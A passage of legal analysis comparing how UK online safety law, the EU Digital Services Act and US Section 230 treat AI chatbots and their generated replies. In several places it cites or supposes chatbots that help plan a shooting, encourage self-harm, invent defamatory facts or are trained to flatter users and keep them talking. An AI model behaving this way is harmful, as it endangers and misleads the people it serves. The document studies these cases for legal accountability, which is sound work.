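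Relying on criminality also raises the problem of intention again, because perhaps nobody intended a sentence that a model composed. Section 216A might solve this by allowing ministers to amend the Act's provisions on bots and automated tools, including section 59(12), which confirms that bot content can amount to an offence. Ministers could specify how a provider should judge intention when no person wrote the words. They cannot amend section 234, which defines harm.

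The reference to facilitating priority offences also helps, because it concerns what people do with a chatbot. If a fraudster asks for a convincing fake bank letter, the service has helped with a fraud even if the letter looks harmless.

The government argued in its memorandum that it could not put detailed duties in the bill because it did not yet have evidence of which measures would work on chatbots. Computing's *Government seeks sweeping powers to tackle online harms* reported critics' concern that giving ministers this authority would weaken democratic scrutiny. Such powers are known as Henry VIII powers because they let a minister rewrite an Act of Parliament. Both Houses must approve the regulations in draft, but this check is limited because Parliament can normally only accept or reject regulations, whereas it can amend a bill line by line.

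### The chatbot offences that Parliament considered

Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer who campaigns for children's safety online, wanted criminal offences instead. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, a transcript of the Lords debate of 18 March 2026, includes one of her amendments. The amendment would have made it an offence to create or supply a chatbot that produces content promoting terrorism or real-world violence, threatening national security, or encouraging activity that threatens public safety. It would also have made it an offence to supply a chatbot without assessing it for such content, or to release one without acting on a risk the provider had found. The maximum sentence would have been five years in prison.

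In a later debate, the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones said her amendments would outlaw coercive design and make senior executives personally liable (Parallel Parliament transcript).

These offences would have treated a chatbot much like a dangerous product. A prosecutor would have looked at what the company supplied and how the company tested it, without having to show who wrote a particular reply or whether anyone intended it, which is an advantage over a system based on illegal content. But the published text does not require the supplier to have known about the content, or even to have been careless. Read literally, it could make a careful company criminally liable because one determined user extracted one violent reply. "Activity which threatens public safety" is also a vague basis for a prison sentence.

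Kidron mainly objected that the government's alternative promised action without guaranteeing any. Its definition of an AI service was almost unlimited, yet officials had told her they intended to narrow it later and could not say which services the final rules would cover. She pointed out that the proposal dealt only with illegal harms and did nothing about coercion. It also gave families nobody to turn to, because Ofcom has no duty to resolve individual complaints and the police do not regard a chatbot as a person who can commit a crime.

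She also objected that the power did not address chatbots that help plan crimes, citing tests by the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which eight out of ten chatbots would help plan a shooting in the US. Section 216A seems wider than she suggested, since it covers the facilitation of offences, although only those on the priority list. Her point about families is stronger, because the regulations could require providers to operate a complaints procedure, but nothing in section 216A provides for compensation.

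The Lords approved her proposed offences that night. Figueiredo (2026), in *Creation of criminal offense for unsafe AI chatbots gets UK lawmakers' backing*, reported the result as a victory for campaigners over the government's preferred approach. But the Lords also accepted the government's power by 83 votes to 64 (UK Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill*, 2026), so the bill went back to the Commons with both schemes in it.

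In the Commons debate, transcribed by Parallel Parliament, the Home Office minister Sarah Jones argued that regulation was more effective and proportionate than criminal law. She said rules under the Online Safety Act would apply to companies abroad and would cover image generators and chatbot toys, which Kidron's amendments would miss. The definition in the published amendment requires a system that mimics a human or human conversation, which is consistent with her point about image generators. Her point about toys is less convincing, because a toy that chats with a child would appear to mimic human conversation.

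Dame Caroline Dinenage, a Conservative MP, replied that the government was concentrating on removing illegal content when it should require companies to prevent harm. Aircraft designers, she said, don't wait for a crash before considering safety features. Her criticism understates the existing duties, which already require risk assessment and preventive measures. Section 216A allows rules about the design of AI services, but only where the design relates to illegal content or priority offences. She also objected to addictive and manipulative features, and that objection still stands because such features need not produce anything illegal.

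The Commons rejected the offences and proposed instead that ministers be required to report on their progress by the end of the year. When the bill returned to the Lords on 16 April, Kidron called this "process not action" and asked peers to insist on her amendments. Lord Hanson of Flint, for the government, said both sides had the same aim but disagreed about the most effective and enforceable way to achieve it (Parallel Parliament transcribed both speeches). Kidron lost the vote by 115 to 121. UK Parliament's record of the vote shows 117 of the 121 were Labour peers, while her support came mainly from Conservatives, Liberal Democrats and crossbenchers.

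RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026), dated 11 June, still described the offences as a proposal on its way to the Commons, six weeks after the bill had become law without them. Parliament enacted narrower offences. Osborne Clarke lists new offences of making, adapting, possessing or supplying software for generating child sexual abuse images or fake intimate images of real people. These apply to companies as well as individuals, but they target tools made or adapted for those purposes, not a general assistant that sometimes encourages self-harm.

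### The December 2026 consultation

On 8 December the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport began consulting on how to use section 216A, including which services the rules should cover and what their providers should have to do. Besides standalone chatbots, the consultation covers image, video and audio generators and tools that act on a user's behalf. The News International's *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (2026) adds code generators and reports that the government is considering targeted exemptions. The government has already decided to regulate. Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) reports that it wants views on how to close the gap and is proposing a new category of AI services supervised by Ofcom.

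Section 216A would let ministers create a separate category for chatbots or widen the definitions of user-to-user and search services to include them. Widening the definitions would subject chatbots to rules written for posts and links. Under a separate category, a provider could owe duties over a reply because its model generated it, whoever counts as the author. For a character library, this could end the dispute over whether a private reply is the content of the user who wrote the character, but only for illegal material. The children's duties in section 12 would still depend on whether the reply is that user's content.

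Providers would have the familiar core duties of assessing how likely their service is to generate illegal material and reducing that risk, and Ofcom could investigate and fine those that did not comply. If a model-only chatbot encouraged someone to hurt themselves, Ofcom could ask what the company knew about such replies and how it had tried to prevent them. It cannot currently do so under the Act's illegal content duties, because they do not apply to such chatbots.

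Ian Murray, the online safety minister, introduced the proposals by saying that parents shouldn't have to wonder what a chatbot is telling their child "behind a closed door". Much of what worries parents is legal, and the government is dealing with children's use of chatbots through separate restrictions.

The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and the government plans to lay regulations before Parliament later that year. Because it will not have laid a draft by the end of 2026, section 249 of the Crime and Policing Act requires it to give Parliament a progress report by 31 December.

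## How the EU Digital Services Act classifies chatbots

Under Article 2, the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies only to intermediary services. If a chatbot is not an intermediary service, its provider has no duties under the DSA, whatever the chatbot writes. The DSA has no counterpart to the UK duties on providers that make pornography with their own software. Companies that run intermediary services have duties but also some protection against liability. A chatbot provider may get only the duties, because the protection is very poorly suited to text that the provider's own model writes.

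### Hosts, platforms and search engines

Article 3 of the EU's *Digital Services Act* (2022) lists three kinds of intermediary service. A mere conduit transmits information that a user provides, or gives people access to a network. A caching service keeps temporary copies of such information to speed up its delivery to other users. A hosting service stores "information provided by, and at the request of, a recipient of the service". A recipient is anyone who uses the service, whether to find information or to make it available.

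An online platform is a hosting service that also disseminates what it stores to the public, at the request of the user who provided it. Social networks and marketplaces are the usual examples. The definition excludes public sharing that is only a minor part of another service, such as the comments section of an online newspaper.

Article 3 defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets people search, in principle, all websites, or all websites in one language, on any subject. It must return results in which people can find information related to their query, but the results can be "in any format". The article does not specify whether a search engine is a conduit, a cache or a host, and lawyers already disagreed about this under the EU's previous law.

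### Whether a reply is information from a user

Prompts probably count as hosted information. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that anyone who types a prompt implicitly asks ChatGPT to store it, because the model needs earlier messages to continue the conversation and people expect to find their old chats.

Lorente and Gardhouse accept an objection by Hacker and colleagues that the model, rather than the user, produces ChatGPT's replies, but they think that prompts and custom GPTs are enough to make ChatGPT a hosting service. Saving a reply in the user's chat history does not make it hosted content, since the user must have provided the information as well as asked for its storage.

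UK law can attribute generated text to the person who applied the tool. Article 3 of the Digital Services Act contains no such rule, so a provider has less support in the EU for arguing that a user supplied a reply by prompting for it. The argument is strongest when the user wrote nearly everything, as when asking a chatbot to correct the spelling in a letter, and weakest when the user asks an open question. Many requests fall in between, such as asking a chatbot to turn rough notes into a complaint about a neighbour, where the allegations come from the user but the model produces the wording.

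To be an online platform, a service must also make the information available to a potentially unlimited number of people. Under Recital 14, this means that users in general must be able to reach the information easily, even if none of them ever does. (Recitals are introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret the articles of an EU law but do not create rules themselves.) Private messages don't qualify, and neither do groups in which a person decides whom to admit. A reply in a private chat therefore fails this test regardless of who provided it.

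Lorente and Gardhouse think that ChatGPT's share links also fail the test. Anyone with the link can open the conversation, but ChatGPT has no public directory where strangers could find it. A public gallery would change that, and they note that Meta has begun sharing some users' chatbot conversations publicly. Custom GPTs already pass the test in most cases, because their creators can publish them for any registered user to find. The same reasoning applies to published characters in a character library.

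| Material | Did a user provide it? | Is it available to the public? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt in a private chat | Yes | No |
| Reply in a private chat | Usually not | No |
| Name and greeting of a published character | Yes | Yes |
| Reply that a user copies into a public post | Yes, by posting it | Yes |
| Reply that the provider's chatbot account posts in a public thread | Doubtful | Yes |

A character library is thus an online platform because of its characters, even if the provider's model writes most of what people read there. A model-only chatbot is at most a host of its users' prompts. Replies from a built-in chatbot's own account are the hardest to classify, because a member who tags the chatbot in a public thread has asked for a public answer but usually has not provided its content.

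### Why the liability exemptions fit generated text poorly

Articles 4 to 6 exempt intermediaries from liability for illegal content that their users provide. Under Article 4, a conduit keeps its exemption only if it does not initiate the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or modify the information. A caching service must not modify the information either. A model that composes an answer selects every word, so Article 4 offers its provider little protection. An assistant that searches the web may keep temporary copies of pages, but it modifies the information when it summarises them. Recital 21 allows technical changes that preserve the integrity of the information, but a paraphrase that adds a false accusation clearly does not preserve it.

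The hosting exemption in Article 6 looks more promising for a chatbot provider because it contains no express ban on modification. It protects a host that does not know about illegal content or removes it quickly after finding out. But it covers only information that a user provided, and recital 18 excludes information that comes from the provider itself.

A provider can lose its neutrality through control as well as knowledge. A company that trains a model and gives it standing instructions has considerable control over its replies, even if nobody there can predict a particular sentence. A provider might argue that the model generates text automatically, and Recital 18 does associate neutrality with "merely technical and automatic processing", but the recital is about processing the user's information. Lorente and Gardhouse report that Hacker and colleagues rely on a 2011 judgment of the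 EU's Court of Justice under which a host can lose its neutral position by promoting what its users post. A chatbot provider intervenes much more than such a host, because its model writes the text.

Under Article 7 of the Digital Services Act, a company does not lose a liability exemption merely because it looks for illegal content in good faith and removes it. A chatbot's safety filters therefore should not count against its provider, and any argument that the provider controls the chatbot's output has to be based on other parts of the system.

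Applying Article 6's liability exemption to chatbot replies would give providers broad protection. Under Recital 22, general awareness that a service contains illegal content does not end the exemption. A company might know that its chatbot sometimes defames people and still claim that it did not know about each new reply, even one that differed only slightly from a reply it had deleted.

Calling ChatGPT an online platform instead of a search engine would not by itself have shielded OpenAI from liability for the chatbot's output. An online platform has no exemption for its own statements, and recital 28 allows search engines to use the exemptions if they meet the conditions. The platform label might have helped OpenAI present the output as other people's material, but a court would still have had to ask who provided it. Stan (2026) argues in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not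 a platform* that the label would have brought OpenAI a liability shield, because platform law protects companies that host what their users upload, but this gives the label too much weight.

According to recital 17, a provider that loses an exemption is liable only if other EU or national law makes it liable. A court can order even an exempt intermediary to stop or prevent an infringement.

Article 8 could matter more to chatbot providers than the exemptions do. It prohibits general obligations to monitor information that intermediaries transmit or store. If prompts count as hosted information, authorities could not use the DSA to require a provider to scan every conversation for signs of illegality. They could probably still require the provider to test the model before release, because test prompts do not come from users.

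### The case for treating a chatbot as a search engine

The DSA's definition of a search engine allows results in any format, so it may cover a chatbot that answers in paragraphs. Lorente and Gardhouse think ChatGPT clearly qualifies when it searches the live web, because it then locates information across websites as older search engines do. The definition refers to searches of "in principle, all websites", which allows for gaps such as sites that opt out. Google indexes about 400 billion documents out of trillions of pages and is still regarded as a search engine.

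According to recital 119 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI systems, a chatbot may provide an online search engine within the meaning of the DSA when it searches, in principle, all websites, adds the results to its existing knowledge and generates "a single output that combines different sources of information". This is good evidence of how EU legislators understood the term two years after the DSA, though a recital in one law cannot change a definition in another.

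In Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), Schaal, Lenner and Akinyemi also argue for a functional reading, which looks at what a service does for people rather than how its software works. They note that the Commission had already read the word "provider" functionally when it fined X €120 million in December 2025. They add that chatbots are displacing traditional search, citing a survey in which publishers expected their search traffic to fall by 43 percent over three years. On the other side, they report estimates of $150 million to €260 million a year for a single large platform's compliance costs. Large effects on publishers do not make a service a search engine, though these figures may show why the EU would want to regulate chatbots.

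Others objected that the definition of a search engine was being stretched. In Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA*, the legal scholar Joan Barata argued that only some features of ChatGPT are strictly search. He wanted to distinguish tools that only help people search from those that deliver elaborated answers, even if those answers are based on a search. This distinction is hard to reconcile with the definition's words "in any format", and it would also raise doubts about whether the AI summaries that Google and Bing now put above their links count as search.

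In Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*, Marco Bassini of Tilburg University argues that a search engine must be an intermediary, which implies that its provider stays essentially neutral towards material that others produced. Most chatbot output does not fit that description. Bassini accepts that the definition of a search engine leaves the format of results open, but notes that generative AI did not have a role comparable to today's when the EU wrote it in 2022.

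Lorente and Gardhouse argue that search engines are hosting services because they store their users' queries, and that ChatGPT does the same. This is slightly awkward, since the provider would become an intermediary because of the questions but owe duties over the answers. Search engines already raise this difficulty, because a page of Google results is not information that the searcher provided, yet the DSA plainly covers Google. The Council, which represents the member states, had proposed listing search engines as a separate kind of intermediary with the exemption for caching. The final text does not include this, so a company can have the duties of a search engine without any assurance that an exemption covers its results.

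The functional reading is much weaker for replies that ChatGPT writes without searching, because the definition requires a search of websites and a model working from memory does not search any. Recital 119 supports this view, since it covers chatbots only "to the extent that" they perform searches. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that training compresses much of the internet into the model, which then retrieves knowledge in a way comparable to using an index. They cite research by Hernandez and colleagues, who found that simple mathematical operations on a model's internal representations approximate retrieval for many factual relations. This may be a fair description of how models recall facts, but it doesn't show that they search websites. An encyclopedia stored on a phone can also answer questions on many subjects without searching websites.

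### The designation of ChatGPT

The DSA imposes extra duties on search engines that the Commission has designated as very large online search engines (VLOSEs) because they have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. Very large online platforms have the same threshold and mostly the same duties.

OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had 120.4 million monthly users in the six months to September 2025. The Commission then began assessing whether to designate it and, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*, hoped to finish in the first quarter of 2026. The Commission designated it on 31 August, by which time the figure had risen to 159.1 million, more than three times the threshold. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) notes that OpenAI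 supplied the number and that the Commission publishes it without endorsing the method behind it. The only other services in the category were Google Search, with 364 million users, and Microsoft's Bing, with 119 million.

The figure of 159.1 million users covers only people who use ChatGPT to search, as an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to the news site Euractiv, according to PYMNTS. Article 3 counts a search engine's users as people who submit a query and see information that the service has "indexed and presented". This definition fits web results better than text a model generates from its training. Lorente and Gardhouse would have counted all of ChatGPT's users, because the model determines when to search. The Commission did not need to settle that question, because search users alone exceeded the Act's threshold.

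The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* describes ChatGPT as an AI system that responds to prompts and queries, "including by searching the web", and therefore as "a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine". The announcement does not address Bassini's point about neutrality or explain what the other part of the hybrid is. The Commission also designated Reddit and Roblox as platforms that day, because their users disseminate third-party content to the public. It did not give this reason for ChatGPT, although Lorente and Gardhouse had argued that custom GPTs also disseminate third-party content to the public.

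The DSA already covered ChatGPT before the August designation, which added stricter duties. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026) that the Commission, and OpenAI in its transparency reports, had treated ChatGPT as an ordinary online search engine since 2024. Vermeulen and Lemoine had proposed this classification in 2023.

News reports disagreed about when the obligations that follow ChatGPT's designation begin. MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU's DSA* (2026) gave the end of November, and PPC Land gave the end of December. The Commission's announcement gives OpenAI four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027". The November date cannot be right, because Article 33 also sets a period of four months.

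### Search results or the whole conversation

It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Stan, drawing on reporting by Politico, gives the example of a local election. The DSA should apply when a user asks ChatGPT to name the candidates, but it may not apply when the user then discusses whom to vote for, even though that discussion could easily include misinformation.

Recital 15 supports this narrow view. When the DSA covers only some of a company's services, its rules apply only to those services. The Commission has designated parts of other products. Vermeulen and Lemoine mention that it designated Snapchat for its social network but not for its messaging, and PPC Land reports that it designated WhatsApp based on users of Channels, a broadcasting feature.

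The announcement designates "ChatGPT", not its search feature. Article 34 also requires a provider to assess risks from the design or functioning of its service "and its related systems, including algorithmic systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function is arguably one of these related systems. The Commission expects to use its investigative powers over related systems too, where applicable.

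This broader view seems more workable, at least for the model itself. Snapchat's private messages are separate from its public posts, whereas ChatGPT gives replies with and without web search in the same conversation, often using the same model. OpenAI could hardly assess the risk of its search answers without examining how that model handles health, elections or a user in distress. But the Act's text does not clearly cover every conversation. If someone talks to ChatGPT about self-harm for several weeks and it searches the web once, the duties cover the answer based on that search. Whether they cover the other replies depends on how the Commission, and eventually the EU courts, interpret "related systems".

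### What OpenAI must do

Article 34 requires OpenAI to assess systemic risks by the date the duties begin, at least once a year after that, and before it introduces any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include the spread of illegal content and negative effects on fundamental rights, elections, public security, public health and children. They also include serious negative consequences for a person's "physical and mental well-being".

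Authorship matters less under the Digital Services Act than under the UK Act. Article 3 defines illegal content as any information that breaks EU or national law, whether or not a user provided it. Most of the other systemic risks do not depend on illegal content. If ChatGPT's design encouraged many people to depend on it emotionally, OpenAI might have to assess that risk even if every message was lawful. The new UK power over AI services would not allow ministers to require such an assessment. The main limitation is that the risk must be systemic, so a single bad reply would not normally be enough, but a pattern of similar replies could be.

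The provider must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it finds. Under Article 35, these may include redesigning features, testing algorithms, verifying users' ages, giving children ways to get support, and marking realistic fake images. Bassini thinks the Commission could require OpenAI to build in emergency mechanisms for users at immediate risk. The rest of the list reflects the rules' origins in social media, with several measures about processing notices and adjusting recommendations.

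An independent auditor must check OpenAI's compliance at least once a year, at the company's expense. OpenAI must also give researchers vetted by the authorities the data they need to study systemic risks. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Other researchers can obtain data that is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface, but this will be of limited use because most conversations are private. Access can also be difficult in practice. PPC Land reports that researchers withdrew six of the eight applications that Germany's regulator had received by the end of 2025.

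OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in Europe in August 2026, and it will have to publish a searchable record of them. It may also have to offer users an alternative to recommendations based on profiling. Bassini asks what counts as a recommender system inside a chatbot that adapts its answers to past conversations. Article 3 also makes it unclear whether this second duty applies, because it defines a recommender system as something an "online platform" uses, but the Commission has designated ChatGPT as a search engine.

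Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* explains that failure to comply can lead to a fine of up to 6 percent of global annual turnover. Any fine is unlikely to come soon. The Commission designated the shopping platform Temu in May 2024, opened proceedings that October and fined it €200 million in May 2026 for failing to properly assess the risks of illegal products.

### The proceedings over Grok

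These duties can also apply to a chatbot because it is part of a very large platform. Agence Europe reports that in October 2025 the Commission said large AI models could fall under the DSA if a company integrated them into a service the Commission had already designated. X is one such service, and on 26 January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into Grok and X's recommender systems after users had made sexualised images of real people with the chatbot.

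Applying X's duties to Grok avoids most of the difficulties with ChatGPT. Those duties extend to the design of X's service and related algorithmic systems, so the Commission does not have to show that Grok is a search engine or count its users separately. It can ask whether X assessed Grok's risks before making it available to members, as Article 34 requires for features likely to have a critical impact. It also does not have to decide, as Ofcom might, whether the member or X generated an image that the Grok account posted. A standalone Grok service is not a very large online search engine (VLOSE), so the Commission could apply X's duties to it only if it counted as a system related to X.

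PPC Land's summary of enforcement up to 31 August 2026 lists the opening of this investigation but no preliminary findings or decision on Grok. The DSA sets no deadline for the Commission to finish it. The €120 million fine in December 2025 came before the investigation and concerned other breaches, including failures in X's record of advertisements.

### False answers and small companion services

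Designation does not determine who is liable when a chatbot makes a false statement about someone. If ChatGPT falsely reports that a teacher has a criminal conviction, OpenAI's risk assessment may show that the company knew such errors were common, which could help the teacher prove fault. But one false answer does not by itself breach Article 34, and the teacher would need a claim under other law, such as the national rules that German courts have begun to apply to AI answers. OpenAI could not defeat that claim merely by citing ChatGPT's status as a search engine, because the liability exemptions still depend on who provided the information.

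The systemic-risk duties largely do not apply to small companion services, because the threshold depends on the number of users and not on how vulnerable they are or how many hours they spend talking. An app with two million lonely users could do serious damage and still be far below the threshold. If the app has a character library, its provider is an online platform and must deal with notices of illegal content, but it does not have to assess the effects of long conversations on users' mental health.

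The provider of a private companion app with no search or sharing features has even fewer duties. The app may count as a host because it stores what users type, in which case its provider has only basic obligations, such as publishing clear terms and a point of contact. If storing those messages does not make it an intermediary, the DSA does not apply, and users must rely on other protections, such as the AI Act's rules on disclosure and manipulation. Someone who uses ChatGPT for company could therefore have more protection under the DSA than someone who uses a companion app.

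## Whether Section 230 protects generated text in the United States

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act gives online services a defence against lawsuits but, unlike the UK and EU statutes, does not require them to assess or reduce risks. A company that faces a claim in the US therefore has a good reason to describe its chatbot's reply as somebody else's information. Congress passed the law in 1996, after courts had held that services that voluntarily removed some offensive posts were liable for the ones they missed. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, recounts this history in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). Congress wanted companies to be able to moderate without becoming responsible for everything that remained.

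### The three elements of the defence

Section 230(c)(1) bars courts from treating the provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as the "publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider". Courts divide this into three elements, and a company must meet all three to be protected.

The first is usually easy to show. An interactive computer service gives multiple users access to a computer server. Goldman's *Court Revives Lawsuit Against Facebook Over Scammy Crypto Ads* describes a federal judge who spent some 500 words on whether Meta's advertising business met this definition and decided that it did. All four kinds of chatbot service should meet it too, because people reach the chatbot through the company's servers. A model that runs entirely on the user's laptop might not.

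The second element is that the claim treats the company as a publisher or speaker. Judges look at the duty the company allegedly broke, whatever the claimant calls the claim. If that duty would require the company to monitor other people's content, the Ninth Circuit treats the claim as barred. A defamation claim meets this element because it holds the company liable for a statement, but a claim that the company broke a specific promise to a user often does not meet it.

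Most of the argument about chatbots concerns the third element, that the information came from someone else. The statute defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of information. A company and a user can therefore both be responsible for the same text, and in that case the company loses the defence.

### Material contribution

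Almost every website influences what its users write, so courts needed a way to tell when influence amounts to development. The Ninth Circuit gave them one in 2008 in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com*. The site matched people who had rooms with people who wanted them. Users had to state their sex, their sexual orientation, whether they had children and what they wanted in a roommate by choosing from answers the site had written. The site used those answers to decide which listings each person saw. It also had an open box for additional comments, where some users wrote discriminatory remarks unprompted.

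The court held that a website helps to develop unlawful content if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. Roommates.com had done so because its compulsory questions, and the searches based on them, allegedly broke housing discrimination law. It kept its Section 230 defence for the open comments, because it had only published what people chose to write.

The judges also said that a site keeps its defence if it corrects a user's spelling or shortens a post, but loses it if it deletes the word "not" from a sentence saying that someone did not steal a work of art, because the deletion makes the sentence libellous. A chatbot can make the same mistake when it shortens an article. Under this test, the amount of text a company changes matters less than whether the change made the text unlawful.

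The test is harder to use when no particular sentence is unlawful. In a defamation case, a court can identify the false accusation and ask who added it. If a chatbot spends several weeks encouraging someone to hurt themselves, the claim is more likely to be that the company was careless, and the danger may lie in the tone and persistence of many replies.

A company that loses the Section 230 defence can still win its case. Roommates.com did so in 2012, when the Ninth Circuit decided that the housing laws did not cover the choice of a roommate.

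### Claims about design

A claimant can also avoid Section 230 through the second element, by suing over something other than publication. The leading case is *Lemmon v. Snap* (Ninth Circuit, 2021). Three young men died when their car left the road at very high speed, shortly after one of them opened a Snapchat filter that displayed his speed. Parents of two of the men alleged that many users believed the app would reward them for passing 100 miles an hour, and that Snap knew this and kept the filter.

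The court allowed the claim to proceed. The parents were suing Snap as the designer of a dangerous product, and Snap could have made the filter safer without monitoring or removing anything its users posted. Snap's Section 230 defense also failed on the third element, because Snap had built the filter itself.

Quinn Emanuel says that claims based on publishing still face strong Section 230 defences, while claims about system design or safety features have sometimes gone ahead. But Section 230 can still bar a claim framed as one about design. In the federal litigation over social media addiction, the trial judge found that it barred claims over many of the features at issue because they were ways of publishing other people's posts. She was also sceptical of the argument that Meta should have warned users about the risks, though the Ninth Circuit notes that she let it continue for the time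 being.

A claimant might argue that a chatbot's provider should have built in a check for signs of crisis. The provider could respond that this would impose a duty to monitor third-party content, because the check would have to read what users type. That argument seems weak when the harm came from the chatbot's own reply. The duty would be to stop the company's software from making a situation worse, and the software already has to read users' messages to work. The provider would have a better argument if the claimant complained only that it failed to notice a dangerous message and alert somebody.

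### The case for protecting replies

The simplest argument for protection is that a chatbot produces nothing until someone prompts it. If a user tells it to write that a neighbour is a thief, the accusation comes from the user. Someone who types the same sentence in a word processor is its author, and nobody would sue the software company.

A second argument is that the words derive from text other people wrote, which a model learns from in training and an assistant that searches the web also finds in current pages. Jess Miers, then a lawyer at the industry group Chamber of Progress, argued in 2023 that Section 230 should protect ChatGPT because its output depends on users' prompts and other people's text. The statute gives this some support. Its definitions cover providers of software that can search, reorganise or translate content, or "pick, choose, analyze, or digest" it, and "digest"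 in ordinary English includes summarising web pages.

Earlier rulings on automated text also support protection. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a Google search result had joined parts of two neighbouring entries in a legal listing, so that a man's name appeared beside the words "indecency with a child", though he had no connection with any such case. The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit held that Section 230 protected Google because its software had only made small automated edits to other people's text. In *Obado v. Magedson* (2014), a federal court in New Jersey extended the protection to search terms that Google suggests automatically. The Ninth Circuit has also protected Yelp's star ratings, which reduce many users' reviews to a single figure that none of them wrote.

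In Fortune (2025), the data-privacy lawyer Collin Walke sets out the general argument that courts have extended Section 230 as far as they can for policy reasons and will continue to do so. Some courts have held that a company is not responsible for the results of an algorithm that treats all content alike. Applied to chatbots, the argument is that the same model answers everyone and its developer does not favour libels over true statements.

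### The case against

Opponents first point out that a chatbot usually writes sentences that appear nowhere else, whereas in the Google cases a person could find the original text and see what the software had copied. Eugene Volokh, a law professor, answers the argument about training data by noting that people also rearrange words they have come across when they speak, and can still be liable for libel. *Defamation by chatbot* (Baughman, 2026) adds that the argument should fail whenever a claimant can prove that the false information did not exist in any form before the chatbot published it.

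Section 230 is hardest to invoke when a chatbot invents facts. If it makes up a criminal conviction, neither the user nor any website supplied the claim, so the chatbot's operator cannot attribute it to another information content provider. New wording alone matters less, because a faithful paraphrase adds nothing unlawful to its source. Under the material contribution test, Section 230 would probably protect a summary that accurately repeats a newspaper's false accusation, but not one that wrongly calls a witness a suspect.

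A claimant can also point to how the company trained and configured the chatbot. The company decides which replies to reward, writes standing instructions and may give the chatbot a personality. These choices are only remotely connected to any single sentence, but they can contribute directly to a pattern across replies. If a company trained its companion chatbot to agree with users and keep them talking, it would be hard to attribute the resulting encouragement to the user alone.

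Both legislators who wrote Section 230 reject protection for generated text. Brown reports in *Does Section 230 Protect AI* that Chris Cox, a former Republican congressman, thinks the companies behind chatbots would not be protected. His co-author Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator, said in 2023 that generative tools such as ChatGPT should not be protected, because the law covers services that host and organise users' speech, not companies' own products. Their agreement carries some political weight, but courts interpret the words Congress enacted and largely discount what legislators say about them decades later.

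At a 2023 Supreme Court hearing about YouTube's recommendations, Justice Neil Gorsuch said that AI can generate poetry and polemics. According to GZERO Media, he thought this went beyond picking, choosing, analysing or digesting content, and so beyond the statute's protection. He was speculating, and the Court decided the case without interpreting Section 230. His remark still exposes a weakness in the argument from the word "digest", because that word is part of the definition of who can claim the defence, while who created the information is a separate element.

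*Generative AI Will Break the Internet*, an article in a Harvard law journal, predicts that courts will expressly deny protection to AI systems that materially contribute to content. This seems right for invented facts and for most answers to open questions. Courts are less likely to deny protection when the chatbot repeats what the user dictated, since the user supplied everything that makes the reply unlawful.

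Section 230 could protect a sentence that a searching assistant copies from a web page but not the next sentence in the same paragraph, which the model composes. A model-only chatbot draws on fewer outside sources, so its provider would have to argue mainly that the user's prompt supplied the content. Section 230 would normally protect a social network from liability for a member's post, but a built-in chatbot's answer beneath that post needs separate analysis.

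### Rulings on generative tools

Four rulings by federal trial judges in northern California deal with AI tools. Three are about advertisements on Meta's platforms, and one is about moderation on X.

| Ruling | What the claimants said the software did | Result under Section 230 |
|---|---|---|
| *Forrest v. Meta* (2024) | Assembled and adjusted advertisements | Claims continued because the facts were in dispute |
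| *Ryan v. X* (2024) | Selected an account for suspension | Defence succeeded against most of the lawsuit |
| *Bouck v. Meta* (March 2026) | Wrote text and made images for advertisements | Defence failed at the first stage |
| *Suddeth v. Meta* (March 2026) | Chose which people saw advertisements | Defence succeeded, but the claimants could amend their complaint |

Scammers used the image of Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire, in Facebook advertisements for fake cryptocurrency investments. Midpage's case summary, *Andrew Forrest v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024), records his allegation that Meta had known about the scams since 2019 and failed to stop them despite his repeated complaints. He said that the scammers supplied only basic material and that Meta's automated system determined how the finished advertisements looked. Meta argued that it had not contributed to what made the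 advertisements unlawful. The judge thought this factual dispute could not be settled from the complaint alone.

*Bouck* involved a similar fraud with shares. According to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Set to Face Fraudulent Pennystock Scam Advertisement Claims* (2026), the investors said they had clicked on advertisements in which well-known figures, including Kevin O'Leary of the television show *Shark Tank*, appeared to promote an investment. The advertisements were part of a "pump-and-dump" scheme, in which fraudsters push up the price of an obscure share and then sell their own holdings. The investors alleged that the scammers had used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that adds generated text, images and video to an advertiser's message.

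Meta described its tools as neutral and said the scammers had provided everything offensive. Tushnet (2026) reports in *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* that Judge Richard Seeborg disagreed, reasoning that a service may structure the information users provide but may not create the information itself. He accepted that the tool would not have produced its language without inspiration from the scammers but held that the language "is still the creation of Meta".

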